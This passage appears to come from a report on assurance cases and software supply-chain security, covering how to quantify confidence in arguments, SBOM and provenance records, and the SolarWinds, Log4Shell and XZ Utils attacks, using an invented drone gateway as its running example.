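Suppose the case for the drone's navigation unit implies a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an attacker misleads it, but the chance is 1 in 20 if the argument is wrong. For an official who is 95 per cent confident in the argument, the risk is about 1 in 385 per year, or 26 times the figure in the case. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A design that lowered the figure in the case a hundredfold would barely reduce the risk, but raising confidence to 99 per cent would cut it by about three-quarters.

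### Words and counts

Reviewers can express confidence as a reasoned judgement, such as "high confidence, but we could not examine the compiler". This shows their reasons, but people interpret the same words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood a "fair chance" of success differently. As an example of misplaced trust in numbers, they cite the space shuttle Challenger. Before it exploded, managers relied on figures that understated the risk, while engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold. A programme can make words less ambiguous by tying them to decisions. For example, "medium" could mean enough confidence to fly over open sea but not near airliners.

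In eliminative argumentation, reviewers can report a count, written x|y, where y is the number of doubts they identified and x is the number they eliminated. The two numbers are kept separate because 3|5 and 30|50 both come to 60 per cent, but the first leaves two doubts and the second leaves twenty. The case with fewer remaining doubts is not necessarily better. Its team may have searched for an afternoon and the other team for a month, or one of its two remaining doubts may be fatal while all twenty of the others are trivial. A team can also change the count by splitting one doubt into ten narrower ones.

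Counts are more useful for following one case over time. Going from 3|5 to 4|5 is progress if the list of doubts hasn't changed. If the team then finds five new doubts, the count becomes 4|10, and the proportion falls even though the system is no worse and the team knows more about it.

### Four subclaims at 95 per cent

The gateway argument holds only if four things are true: software can get in only through the gateway, the signature check works, only the manufacturer can sign, and the gateway installs exactly the file it checked. Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each. That figure is a subjective probability, expressing the reviewers' judgement rather than a measured frequency.

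If the four subclaims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Independence means that learning one subclaim is false would not change anybody's confidence in the others. This assumption is often doubtful, for example if the same engineer checked all four.

Without any assumption about dependence, reviewers can still add up the doubts:

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.80

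To see why, imagine 100 equally plausible descriptions of the gateway, with each subclaim false in five of them. In the best case, all four subclaims are false in the same five descriptions, and the joint figure is 0.95. In the worst case, the four sets of five do not overlap, so 20 descriptions contain a false subclaim and the joint figure is 0.80, which is the most that can be guaranteed.

| Subclaims, each held at 0.95 | All true, if independent | Guaranteed without assuming independence | Needed in each to guarantee 0.95 overall |
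|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.9875 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.9975 |

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that a fragment of a case with only seven components needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall. A full case can have hundreds of claims, and people cannot reliably tell 99.5 per cent confidence from 99.95 by judgement. The overall confidence calculated for a large case will therefore either be low or depend on inputs that nobody can defend.

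A low score does not mean that the system is probably insecure. The top-level claim may be true even if a subclaim is false, for instance if the navigation unit has a second way in that also rejects unsigned software. Splitting one vague claim into four precise ones usually improves the argument but may lower its score, so a supplier who has to reach a target score has a reason to keep claims vague.

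Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations. By 2025 they no longer did so for general use, because the confidence in the top-level claim was always very low and hardly depended on the structure of the argument. They now choose a formula according to why a claim has several subclaims. With four subclaims at 0.95, the choice makes an enormous difference:

| Role of the four subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
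|---|---|---|
| Steps in a sequence, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed | 0.95⁴ | 0.81 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 0.95 |
| Each is independent support for the same claim | 1 − 0.05⁴ | 0.999994 |

The average makes sense if chance decides which part of the problem the system meets next, as with the weather. It can mislead in security, because the attacker chooses which part to target. If the drone had four ports and the claim was that none of them let in unsigned software, all four would have to be secure. The right figure would then be about 0.80 rather than the average, even though Bloomfield and Rushby include claims divided by component among the uses they suggest for averaging.

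The formula for independent support also has a problem. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, assessors are 95 per cent confident from testing, and 90 per cent confident from static analysis, that a program contains no unreachable code. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by their 90 per cent confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent, which leaves just under 90 per cent. This is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, although nobody has found anything wrong with the tests. Their formula for overlapping evidence would give at least 95 per cent.

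### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network is a diagram of the things people are unsure about, with arrows showing which affect which and a table of probabilities for each. Software can then calculate how a change in one affects the rest. The network's main advantage is that it can represent a shared cause of error.

Suppose a proof and a set of tests both support the claim that the gateway's signature check works, and each leaves a 5 per cent doubt. If the doubts were independent, the combined doubt would be 0.25 per cent. But engineers derived both the proof and the tests from one specification, and 3 of the 5 percentage points come from the chance that this specification is wrong. If it is wrong, both fail together, so the combined doubt is about 3 per cent, twelve times what it would be if the doubts were independent.

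Engineers cannot generate such a network automatically from an assurance case, because the diagram of the argument does not include the shared causes. They have to think of those causes themselves and supply all the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in their own demonstration were "plucked from the air". They consider the relationships more important than the values, and use the network to ask "what if" questions.

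Dempster–Shafer theory lets a reviewer leave part of their belief undecided. For example, a reviewer might assign 0.7 to "the claim is true", 0.1 to "it is false" and 0.2 to "I can't tell". The belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility is 0.9, which is everything not assigned to "false". An ordinary probability of 0.5 can mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none, and Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases.

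Combining sources is the difficult part. Dempster's original rule multiplies the figures from independent sources, discards contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. Suppose a test report gives 0.9 to "secure" and 0.1 to "undecided", while a report of a successful break-in gives 0.9 to "not secure" and 0.1 to "undecided". The rule discards the contradiction, which accounts for 0.81 of the total, and scales the rest to 0.47 for secure, 0.47 for not secure and 0.05 for undecided. An official who saw only these figures would not learn that somebody had broken in. Researchers have proposed many other rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details are unsettled.

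### Graydon and Holloway's tests

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' own example and then changed its inputs. They found implausible results for nine techniques. They could not test the other three this way, because two came without an example they could reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

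In one test, Graydon and Holloway took an argument that covered 21 hazards and cut the rating for the evidence about one of them from 0.80 to 0.05, which meant almost no support. The calculated support for the overall safety claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. They then described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The overall figure dropped to 0.079, and the technique rated the argument unacceptable. Good evidence about some hazards could therefore hide the lack of evidence about another, depending on how the hazards were divided up.

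Another technique used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated its hazards. With 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the result was 89.5 per cent. When Graydon and Holloway reduced that confidence to 0.1 per cent, meaning that the list was almost certainly incomplete, the result fell only to 86.4 per cent.

A questionnaire-based technique asked whether the person who checked a hazard log was independent of its author, and whether there were records of attendance and information about competence. Two incompetent engineers could earn top marks if they worked separately and kept good records, because any information about their competence would count, even if it showed they were incompetent.

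The inventors of only two techniques had tested them on people. One test was an experiment with 31 master's students, which used the same data to set up the technique and to assess it. The other was a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Neither test shows that the figures the techniques produce are right. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone recommended them as part of the basis for approving a critical system. They also noted that a systematic method is not necessarily better than unaided judgement. Its answers may be repeatable without being useful, as they would be if it always returned "medium confidence".

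### Numbers as a way to compare

Bloomfield and Rushby still use numbers, but only at the end of a longer assessment. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is logically sound and the evidence good enough. They then challenge the case with defeaters and sort the remaining doubts by risk. Even one serious doubt has to be dealt with, but a small number of minor ones may be acceptable, so ten might be tolerable but not a hundred.

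To judge whether evidence is good enough, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure they describe compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The claim that the gateway installs only signed software is supported by a test in which it rejected 50,000 forged files. A sound gateway would certainly pass this test. A faulty one might pass 90 per cent of the time, because its most likely fault is to read the file twice, once to check it and once to install it, and the test does not exercise that fault. The measure would then be 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05, so the evidence would be nearly worthless despite the number of files. If the testers also swap files between the check and the installation, so that a faulty gateway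 passes only 10 per cent of the time, the measure rises to 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise assessors to reason this way in words such as "low" and "high", without calculating.

They also use this order of work to answer Graydon and Holloway. A subclaim with almost no support would fail the logical review, so nobody would go on to average it with twenty good ones. For the incomplete hazard list, they multiply confidence in the other subclaims by confidence that the list is complete. If these are 90 and 85 per cent, the result is 76.5 per cent, which is far more sensible than 89.5.

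The answer is only partly convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their new one, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. Protection therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement rather than the arithmetic, and if they wrongly accept a weak subclaim, an average can hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the counterexamples about how hazards are divided as contrived. A better defence is to weight each part by its risk. If two equally weighted subclaims have confidence of 95 and 50 per cent, the average is 72.5 per cent. Splitting the first into ten, each at 95 per cent, raises a simple average to 90.9 per cent, but if the ten share the original weight, the average stays at 72.5 per cent.

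The numbers are most defensible when assessors use them to find the weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments for different levels of assurance. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about software for Assurance 2.0, describes these uses and rules out using the numbers for the overall decision. A programme manager could, for example, calculate confidence in the gateway's case with and without the mathematical proof, using the same method and the same assessors. The difference would help the manager judge whether the proof was worth its cost, even if neither figure was accurate.

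Practitioners seem to share this caution. In 2024 researchers interviewed 19 people who had contributed to real assurance cases. The most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparison with checklists. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They said that confidence methods meant extra work, came with too little guidance and gave results that were subjective or hard to trust. Nineteen interviews cannot establish how common these views are or whether the methods work.

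### Do assurance cases improve systems?

All these methods assess one case at a time. They do not show whether writing cases makes systems safer or more secure than spending the same money on something else would.

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an influential criticism of safety cases in 2011. Her main concern was confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, but safety engineering is most useful when engineers look for ways the system is unsafe. She also objected that there was little evidence that safety cases worked. The Nimrod safety case is a good example of the bias, although one bad case is not enough to establish how common it is.

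In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) reviewed the evidence on assurance cases for NASA. They identified seven claims made for assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. An earlier NASA report described twelve example uses from a range of fields (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015). Such examples show that people find the method usable, but not what would have happened without it.

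Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, note that the 2017 review relied entirely on published literature and on what interviewees said about their own work, and that very little of the literature was systematic empirical research. They call the evidence for the method's value weak, even though all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated.

They still defend the method against some of the criticism. They say it is false that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, as one objection assumes, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. They add that most other safety activities have not been shown to be worth their cost either. This is fair, but it is not a reason to prefer assurance cases to the alternatives. Some researchers think that detailed standards for each industry would be a better use of the money. *Understanding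 and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, describes the expected advantage of an explicit argument over such standards, which is that it can in principle fit a particular system more closely and adapt faster to new technology. Nobody has measured whether it does so in practice.

Outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias, but they usually arrive late and only occasionally. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that a separate team write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion, as part of the work. For the gateway, the countercase would argue that an outsider can install unsigned software. It needs only one strong argument to succeed, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability. This gives the team a reason to look for flaws, but as of their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how well it works.

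### A study that could decide it

Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare rival explanations of how safety cases change what engineers do. They outline a study of aircraft software in which some projects write a structured safety case, others keep a detailed hazard log, and others produce the documents that the aviation software standard requires. Researchers would first compare how well engineers understood and controlled the hazards, and then count safety events caused by software over five years. Habli and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on the system. A more rigorous argument might add little for a conventional braking system but might reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself.

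Such a study would be realistic but hard to interpret, because the projects would differ in many ways besides their paperwork, and accidents are rare. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay to develop a system twice for a controlled experiment, so they expect researchers to rely mostly on close observation of real projects.

Security researchers have an easier option for small components, because software is easy to copy and an attack team can test it within weeks. They could give many teams the same gateway with 20 flaws planted in its design and code. Half the teams, chosen at random, would write an assurance case. The others would spend the same number of hours on testing and code review, since otherwise the study might show only that extra work helps. Attackers who did not know which method each team had used would then count the remaining flaws.

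This would still take a lot of people. If teams typically removed 10 of the 20 flaws, with a standard deviation of 4, researchers would need nearly 30 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 13. The same experiment could also test the confidence measures. Before the attacks began, reviewers would state how confident they were that each gateway would resist them. If their figures were accurate, about 95 per cent of the gateways rated at 95 per cent would do so.

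## Tracing what software contains and how it was built

Reviewers may learn little about the drone's gateway from its source code alone, because the gateway runs a compiled program that somebody else built from that code. They also need evidence that the program came from the code they read, and to know what else went into it.

### The path to the aircraft and three attacks on it

Software reaches the drone in six stages, and an attacker can interfere at any of them:

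- Source: the supplier's engineers write code and keep every version in a repository.
- Dependencies: they add other people's code, such as a library that unpacks compressed files. That library may need further libraries, which are called nested or transitive dependencies.
- Build: a server compiles everything into a program that can run.
- Signing: the supplier signs the program with its secret key.
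- Delivery: the supplier sends the program to the technicians, who install it.
- Update: the supplier repeats the process for each new version.

In 2020 the American company SolarWinds unknowingly shipped a back door in Orion, its program for managing computer networks, after attackers compromised its build stage. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. *SLSA Deep Dive*, by a developer who writes as kt, explains that malware on the build server waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a malicious version, and put the original back afterwards. The repository stayed clean, and the finished program carried SolarWinds' genuine signature. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the compromised program.

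Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that many programs depend on to keep logs. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed that if a program logged a message containing a certain instruction, Log4j could fetch code from an attacker's server and run it. Sometimes an attacker only had to type the instruction into a login form. Log4j's developers had added the feature without seeing the danger, and nobody had tampered with the library. Many organisations then struggled to find out where they used Log4j, because it was often a dependency of a dependency.

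The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems, came from one of its maintainers. Somebody calling themselves Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and gained the right to publish releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a back door that affected remote logins. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in test files in the repository, but part of the script that activated it was only in the release archives. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the cause before the versions spread widely.

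### Inventories of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components and their dependencies. The latest official list of what it should contain is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US civilian cybersecurity agency published in July with 17 partner agencies. It has 17 data fields:

- Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence and dependencies, plus a hash (a short code that changes if the file does) and the method used to calculate it.
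- Nine describe the SBOM itself: its author, the author's signature, the date, the SBOM's version, the name and version of the tool, the name and version of the data format, and whether the author made it before, during or after the build.

The two widely used SBOM formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and CISA advises buyers to accept either. The previous official list, from 2021, had seven fields and covered only direct dependencies. The new list covers nested dependencies at every depth, so that a buyer who doesn't find a component in the SBOM can conclude that a flaw in it does not affect them. Authors must also mark any missing information as unknown or deliberately withheld. These are recommendations, so buyers who want them have to put them in the contract.

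Before the build, a tool can generate an SBOM from the files in which developers declare their dependencies. The best of these is a lock file, which gives the exact version of every direct and nested dependency. After the build, a tool can look for traces of known components in the compiled program. This method is less precise but may reveal code that nobody declared.

The author's signature on an SBOM shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is correct. CISA's minimum elements do not cover the accuracy of the contents, but CISA suggests searching the compiled program for unlisted components.

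### How accurate the inventories are

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three popular SBOM tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with the projects' lock files. The average share of dependencies that each tool listed was:

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 44% | 100% |
| Trivy | 33% | 84% |
| cdxgen | 99% | 99% |

The JavaScript figures are low largely because Syft and Trivy often exclude development dependencies, which programmers use to build or test a program but which don't run in the finished product. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production dependencies and none of the 4,930 development ones. In projects that used a different package manager, it listed both kinds. Prado and colleagues argue that both inventories are useful, because attackers also target development tools. CISA defines a dependency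 as something a component needs in order to operate, which appears to exclude most build tools. A buyer worried about an attack like the one on SolarWinds should therefore request a separate inventory of the build environment.

Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs when there was no lock file. An empty SBOM looks the same whether the program has no dependencies or the tool failed to find them, so a buyer should ask which files the tool read.

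*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) found that, with a suitable lock file, Syft and Trivy listed every component name and version correctly in 1,936 projects written in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. Trivy's lower score on Rust in the later study suggests that even a lock file does not guarantee a complete SBOM.

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, can generate SBOMs automatically. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 of them and found that none met even the 2021 minimum, because all of them lacked the supplier's name. Only 41 per cent of the Java projects' SBOMs and 30 per cent of the Python ones gave a version for every direct dependency. If a direct dependency had no version, the tool left out all the dependencies beneath it. A search of the SBOM for Log4j, a Java library, could therefore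 find nothing even though the program contained a nested copy.

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that every tool tested was less than 20 per cent accurate on suppliers and licences. A defence buyer needs the supplier's name to judge whether a foreign government could influence a component, so somebody may have to enter the name by hand.

All these studies used open-source projects, mostly ones that declare their dependencies in standard files. Embedded software in C often contains code copied from elsewhere, which such files don't list. CISA wants authors to list copied code as a dependency, but they can do this only if they know about it.

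### Statements about vulnerabilities

When a scanner matches a component to a known vulnerability, the buyer still needs to know whether an attacker can exploit that vulnerability in the product. The supplier can answer in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which identifies the product and the vulnerability and gives a status: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A good "not affected" statement also gives a reason, for example that the product never calls the flawed function.

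VEX is only a format, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, the supplier still has to work out whether a vulnerability affects the product. Automated tools disagree widely about which vulnerabilities are present. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools on the same 48 containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The number of vulnerabilities each tool reported ranged from 191 to 18,680. The two most similar tools agreed on 69 per cent of their combined findings, and no other pair reached 40 per cent. The tools disagreed mainly because they consulted different vulnerability databases. A buyer should therefore ask which tool and database the supplier used, and who checked the result.

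### Signed build provenance

Provenance is a verifiable record of where software came from and how it was built. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the build system's identity, its instructions and settings, and hashes of the dependencies as typical contents. The build system signs the record to make an attestation. The buyer then checks the signature, compares the program's hash with the one in the record, and confirms that the source and build system are as expected.

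Signing software usually requires a supplier to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead issues keys that work only briefly and are tied to the signer's online identity. It records each signature in a public log, where the supplier can check for signatures that someone else made in its name.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification, ranks builds by how hard it is to tamper with them or forge their provenance. The levels in SLSA's *Build* track are:

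| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Prevents tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Prevents most adversaries from tampering during the build |

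These levels cover only the build. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025, also has a track for source code. Tracks for dependencies and the build environment are still in development.

Malicious software can have valid provenance. In May 2026, attackers got malicious code into a cache, a store of reusable files, that the open-source project TanStack used to build its releases. SLSA (2026) reports that they published 84 malicious packages whose provenance pointed to the correct repository and release process. The shared cache had let one build influence another, which SLSA Level 3 is supposed to prevent. A buyer who checked only the signature and the repository's name would have accepted the packages.

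Companies also find provenance hard to use. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants in a September 2025 industry meeting were often unsure how to apply the levels, and struggled to verify large volumes of records and to replace old keys.

### Building the same program twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program, down to the last bit. An independent laboratory can then build the gateway's program itself and compare hashes. If the hashes match, an attacker who tampered with one build would have had to corrupt the other in the same way.

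Small differences can spoil the comparison. For example, many build tools insert the current time into the program, so two untampered builds made a minute apart have different hashes. Engineers have to remove such variations and use the same version of every tool for each build. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that SLSA dropped reproducible builds from version 1.0 because they were so hard to achieve.

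*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes another industry meeting, where several participants saw little value in reproducible builds and preferred provenance. But provenance depends on trusting the build system that signed it, and comparing the output with a second build can reveal that this trust was misplaced. For a small critical program such as the gateway's, the extra work seems justified. The comparison would still miss a back door that a corrupted compiler inserted into both builds, so the laboratory should get its compiler from an independent source.

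### Which record would have revealed which attack

| Record | SolarWinds | Log4Shell | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM | No | Not the flaw, but later the products that contained Log4j | Not the back door, but later the systems with the two bad versions |
| VEX statement | No | Later, which products were exploitable | Later, which systems were exploitable |
| Signed provenance | Perhaps, at Level 3 | No | That the archives did not come straight from the repository |
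| Independent build from the repository | Yes | No | Yes, if somebody investigated the differences |

An SBOM for Orion would have looked normal, because the attackers altered SolarWinds' own code rather than adding a component. Level 2 provenance would not have helped, since the compromised build server would have signed it. Level 3 might have stopped the attack, but it protects only against most adversaries, and a foreign intelligence service is more capable than most. An independent build from the clean repository would have produced a different program from the one SolarWinds shipped.

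For XZ Utils, a rule that releases must come straight from the repository would have removed one place to hide the script. Jia Tan could still have added it to the repository, but other people would have had a chance to notice it there. Comparing the release archives with the repository would also have revealed the script, but such archives normally contained some extra generated files, so a reviewer would have had to examine every difference.

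SLSA's *Supply chain threats* page recommends approval by two authorised people as a practical test of whether a source change reflects the producer's intent. Requiring a second approval would have made the attack harder, although a tired volunteer might have approved a trusted colleague's test files without examining them.

None of these records would have revealed Log4Shell before its discovery, because the library contained exactly the code that its maintainers had approved. Nor would they reveal a back door that a trusted maintainer writes openly into the source and reviewers fail to recognise. Someone would have to find it through code review or testing, or by chance.

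### From a new flaw to a decision

Suppose the drone's ground station runs a small program called ChartView, which shows ships on a map. The products are invented, and this is part of ChartView's SBOM:

| Component | Version | Producer | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartView | 1.2 | The drone's supplier | TileDraw |
| TileDraw | 3.1 | A mapping company | QuickUnpack |
| QuickUnpack | 2.3 | An open-source project | Nothing |

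One morning the QuickUnpack project announces that in versions 2.0 to 2.4, a malformed file can let an attacker run code. Version 2.5 fixes the flaw. The programme could proceed as follows:

1. Search every system's SBOM for QuickUnpack. The search finds ChartView, although its developers may never have heard of QuickUnpack. An SBOM that listed only direct dependencies would have stopped at TileDraw.
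2. Check that the SBOM matches the installed program by comparing hashes. If they differ, the SBOM may describe another version.
3. Find out whether an attacker can reach the flaw. TileDraw calls QuickUnpack whenever it opens a compressed map, and the ground station downloads maps over a network. Anyone who can alter a map on the way can therefore attack the program.
4. Compare this with the supplier's VEX statement. Here the supplier claims "not affected" because ChartView uses only uncompressed maps. An engineer opens a compressed map, and it loads, so the statement is wrong.
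5. Decide what to do. The programme manager blocks map downloads that day, has the crew load checked maps from a disc, and orders a repaired version. The authorising official is told about the remaining risk.
6. Check the repair. The supplier delivers ChartView 1.3 with a new SBOM that lists QuickUnpack 2.5, and with new provenance. The engineers confirm that the hashes match, repeat the relevant tests and allow downloads again.

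The third step takes the most skill, and it rules out most alerts. When Zhou and colleagues checked 113 reported vulnerabilities in 16 projects by hand, they confirmed only nine, although the SBOMs were accurate. The usual reason for a false alarm was that the project never ran the vulnerable code. Automated analysis of which functions a program calls removed 62 per cent of the false alarms. In a larger sample, *CAPE* (2026) classed 43 per cent of 6,138 reported vulnerabilities as unreachable, though the share ranged from none to 76 per cent across projects.

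A programme should analyse each match, because treating every one as an emergency would waste most of its effort, and dismissing matches without analysis would have missed the flaw in ChartView. It should also keep its list of unreachable flaws, because an update may start using the flawed code.

### Section 3.5 of Instruction 8430.01

In August 2024 the U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* directed programmes to require software bills of materials (SBOMs) in new contracts, extend the requirement to subcontractors at all levels, and monitor the SBOMs for vulnerabilities. Commercial products needed an SBOM only if one was commercially available. The policy excluded cloud services and did not require build provenance.

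The Department of War's 2026 instruction on software, number 8430.01, goes further. Section 3.5 spells out the machine-readable evidence that all software on the Department's networks and systems now needs, including firmware and cloud services. Early research and prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use. The evidence must cover:

- Composition: an accurate SBOM that includes commercial products, open-source software and their nested dependencies.
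- Build integrity: provenance from a secure, automated build process, and attestations that show an unbroken chain of custody.
- Application security: evidence that the software meets measurable requirements for such things as access control, checking of inputs, encryption, safety and recovery from failure.

This evidence then goes to the people who assess and authorise the system.

Before adopting any third-party component, a programme must consider six risk factors. For QuickUnpack, it might ask:

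| Risk factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Sustainment | Is the project active, and can it provide support? |
| Source trustworthiness | Did our copy come from a trustworthy source, and can we trace its origin? |
| Dependencies | What security problems and licence duties come with its own components? |
| Security posture | What evidence shows that the developers repair flaws promptly? |
| Integrity protections | Do they sign releases and support reproducible builds? |
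| Foreign influence | Could an adversary own, fund, contribute to or control the project? |

Open-source components need three further checks, unless they are trivial. The programme must find out who controls the project, particularly whether it is an established foundation or a small group that nobody audits. It must examine the community's health, including how carefully members review changes, how they disclose flaws, and the record of the main maintainers. It must also check the licence, since some can oblige a user to publish source code.

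A reviewer who applied these checks to XZ Utils in 2023 would have had good reason to worry, because the library was widely used but depended on very few volunteers. However, Jia Tan's record would have counted in the project's favour. The checks are better at finding projects that need closer examination or more support than at identifying a patient attacker.

Section 3.5 leaves several decisions to later standards. The Department's chief information officer will define evidence formats and set the deadline for vendors to report serious vulnerabilities. The SBOM must follow "DoW-approved standards", but the section does not name SPDX, CycloneDX or CISA's minimum elements. It also does not set an SLSA level or a pass mark for the risk factors. A contract can fill these gaps, for example by requiring CISA's 2026 elements for all software and SLSA Level 3 for critical components.

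One sentence directs the Department's own organisations to "produce" all covered software with a secure build process, which is hard to apply as written because covered software includes products they buy. They cannot run a commercial vendor's build server, so they will presumably have to ask the vendor for provenance and decide how far to trust it.

### Using the records in an assurance case

These records support claims about origin and composition. For the gateway, one branch of the case might be:

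- Claim: the installed program came from the source code that the reviewers read.
  - Argument: trace the installed file to a build, and the build to the reviewed source.
    - Claim: the installed file is the one that the build platform produced.
      - Evidence: its hash matches the one in the signed provenance.
    - Claim: the build platform started from the reviewed source and the listed dependencies.
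      - Evidence: the provenance contains their hashes.
    - Claim: nobody altered the program during the build or forged the provenance.
      - Evidence: an assessment of the build platform, and an independent build with the same hash.

The last subclaim is the one that was false at SolarWinds. Without it, the branch would be an argument that the paperwork is consistent.

Hashes can also tie other evidence to the right version of the software. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that link each measurement to the hashes of its inputs. If the gateway's test report included the program's hash, a reviewer could check whether the supplier had tested the version it delivered.

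An SBOM supports the claim that the supplier knows what is in the program, provided that somebody has looked for unlisted components, but not the claim that the program has no flaws, even with a clean dependency scan. If the gateway still reads each file twice, perfect provenance would show that the program is genuine but would not reveal that flaw.

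## Checking suppliers: self-attestation, outside assessment and exclusion

Suppliers write most of the records about their own software. If the gateway's supplier compiles the SBOM, runs the build platform and reports the test results, a buyer who trusts those records is also trusting the company. Governments have four main ways to decide whether to do so:

| Method | Main cost | Strength | How it fails |
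|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation: the supplier vouches for itself | Low, mostly the supplier's staff time | Covers thousands of suppliers and makes a named person responsible | Careless suppliers sign too |
| Outside assessment: an independent firm checks | Assessors' fees and months of waiting | Somebody other than the seller has seen the evidence | The assessor wants repeat business, or checks only the paperwork |
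| Inspection: the buyer examines the software | Tools and skilled staff, at the buyer's expense | The buyer sees the code itself | The inspectors miss a flaw, or examine a different version from the one installed |
| Exclusion: the buyer bars the supplier | Replacing the product, and sometimes a lawsuit | Works even if nobody can find a flaw | The buyer loses a sound product, or overlooks the supplier's code inside another product |

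### A signed promise about development practices

The US government based its self-attestation on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*. The framework's practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting code from tampering, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Version 1.1, from February 2022, was still the latest final version in May 2026, but NIST had released a draft of version 1.2 with new practices and examples. A contract that cites the framework should therefore name the version.

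In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain a self-attestation before they used certain software from outside producers. A second memorandum, M-23-16, adjusted the scope and deadlines in 2023. CISA published a "common form" for the purpose in March 2024. An officer with authority to bind the company signed that it did four things, in paraphrase:

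- It develops and builds software in secured environments, with measures such as multi-factor login and activity logs.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
- It keeps provenance for its own code and for other people's components, as far as feasible.
- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release and gives outsiders a way to report them.

A supplier that could not sign the self-attestation could submit a plan to close the gaps. Suppliers could also send a report from an accredited independent assessor instead of signing. Knowingly signing a false statement could be a crime.

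*Software De-Simplified*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the self-attestation form to the SolarWinds attack and similar incidents. But a signature shows only what a company believes about itself. SolarWinds' managers did not know about the malware on their build server, so they might have signed in good faith. The form would have helped only if having to sign it had made someone examine that server first.

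How much a signature tells the buyer also depends on who else would sign. Suppose 95 per cent of careful suppliers sign, and so do 80 per cent of careless ones. On the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one, the signature scores:

(0.95 − 0.80) / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.09

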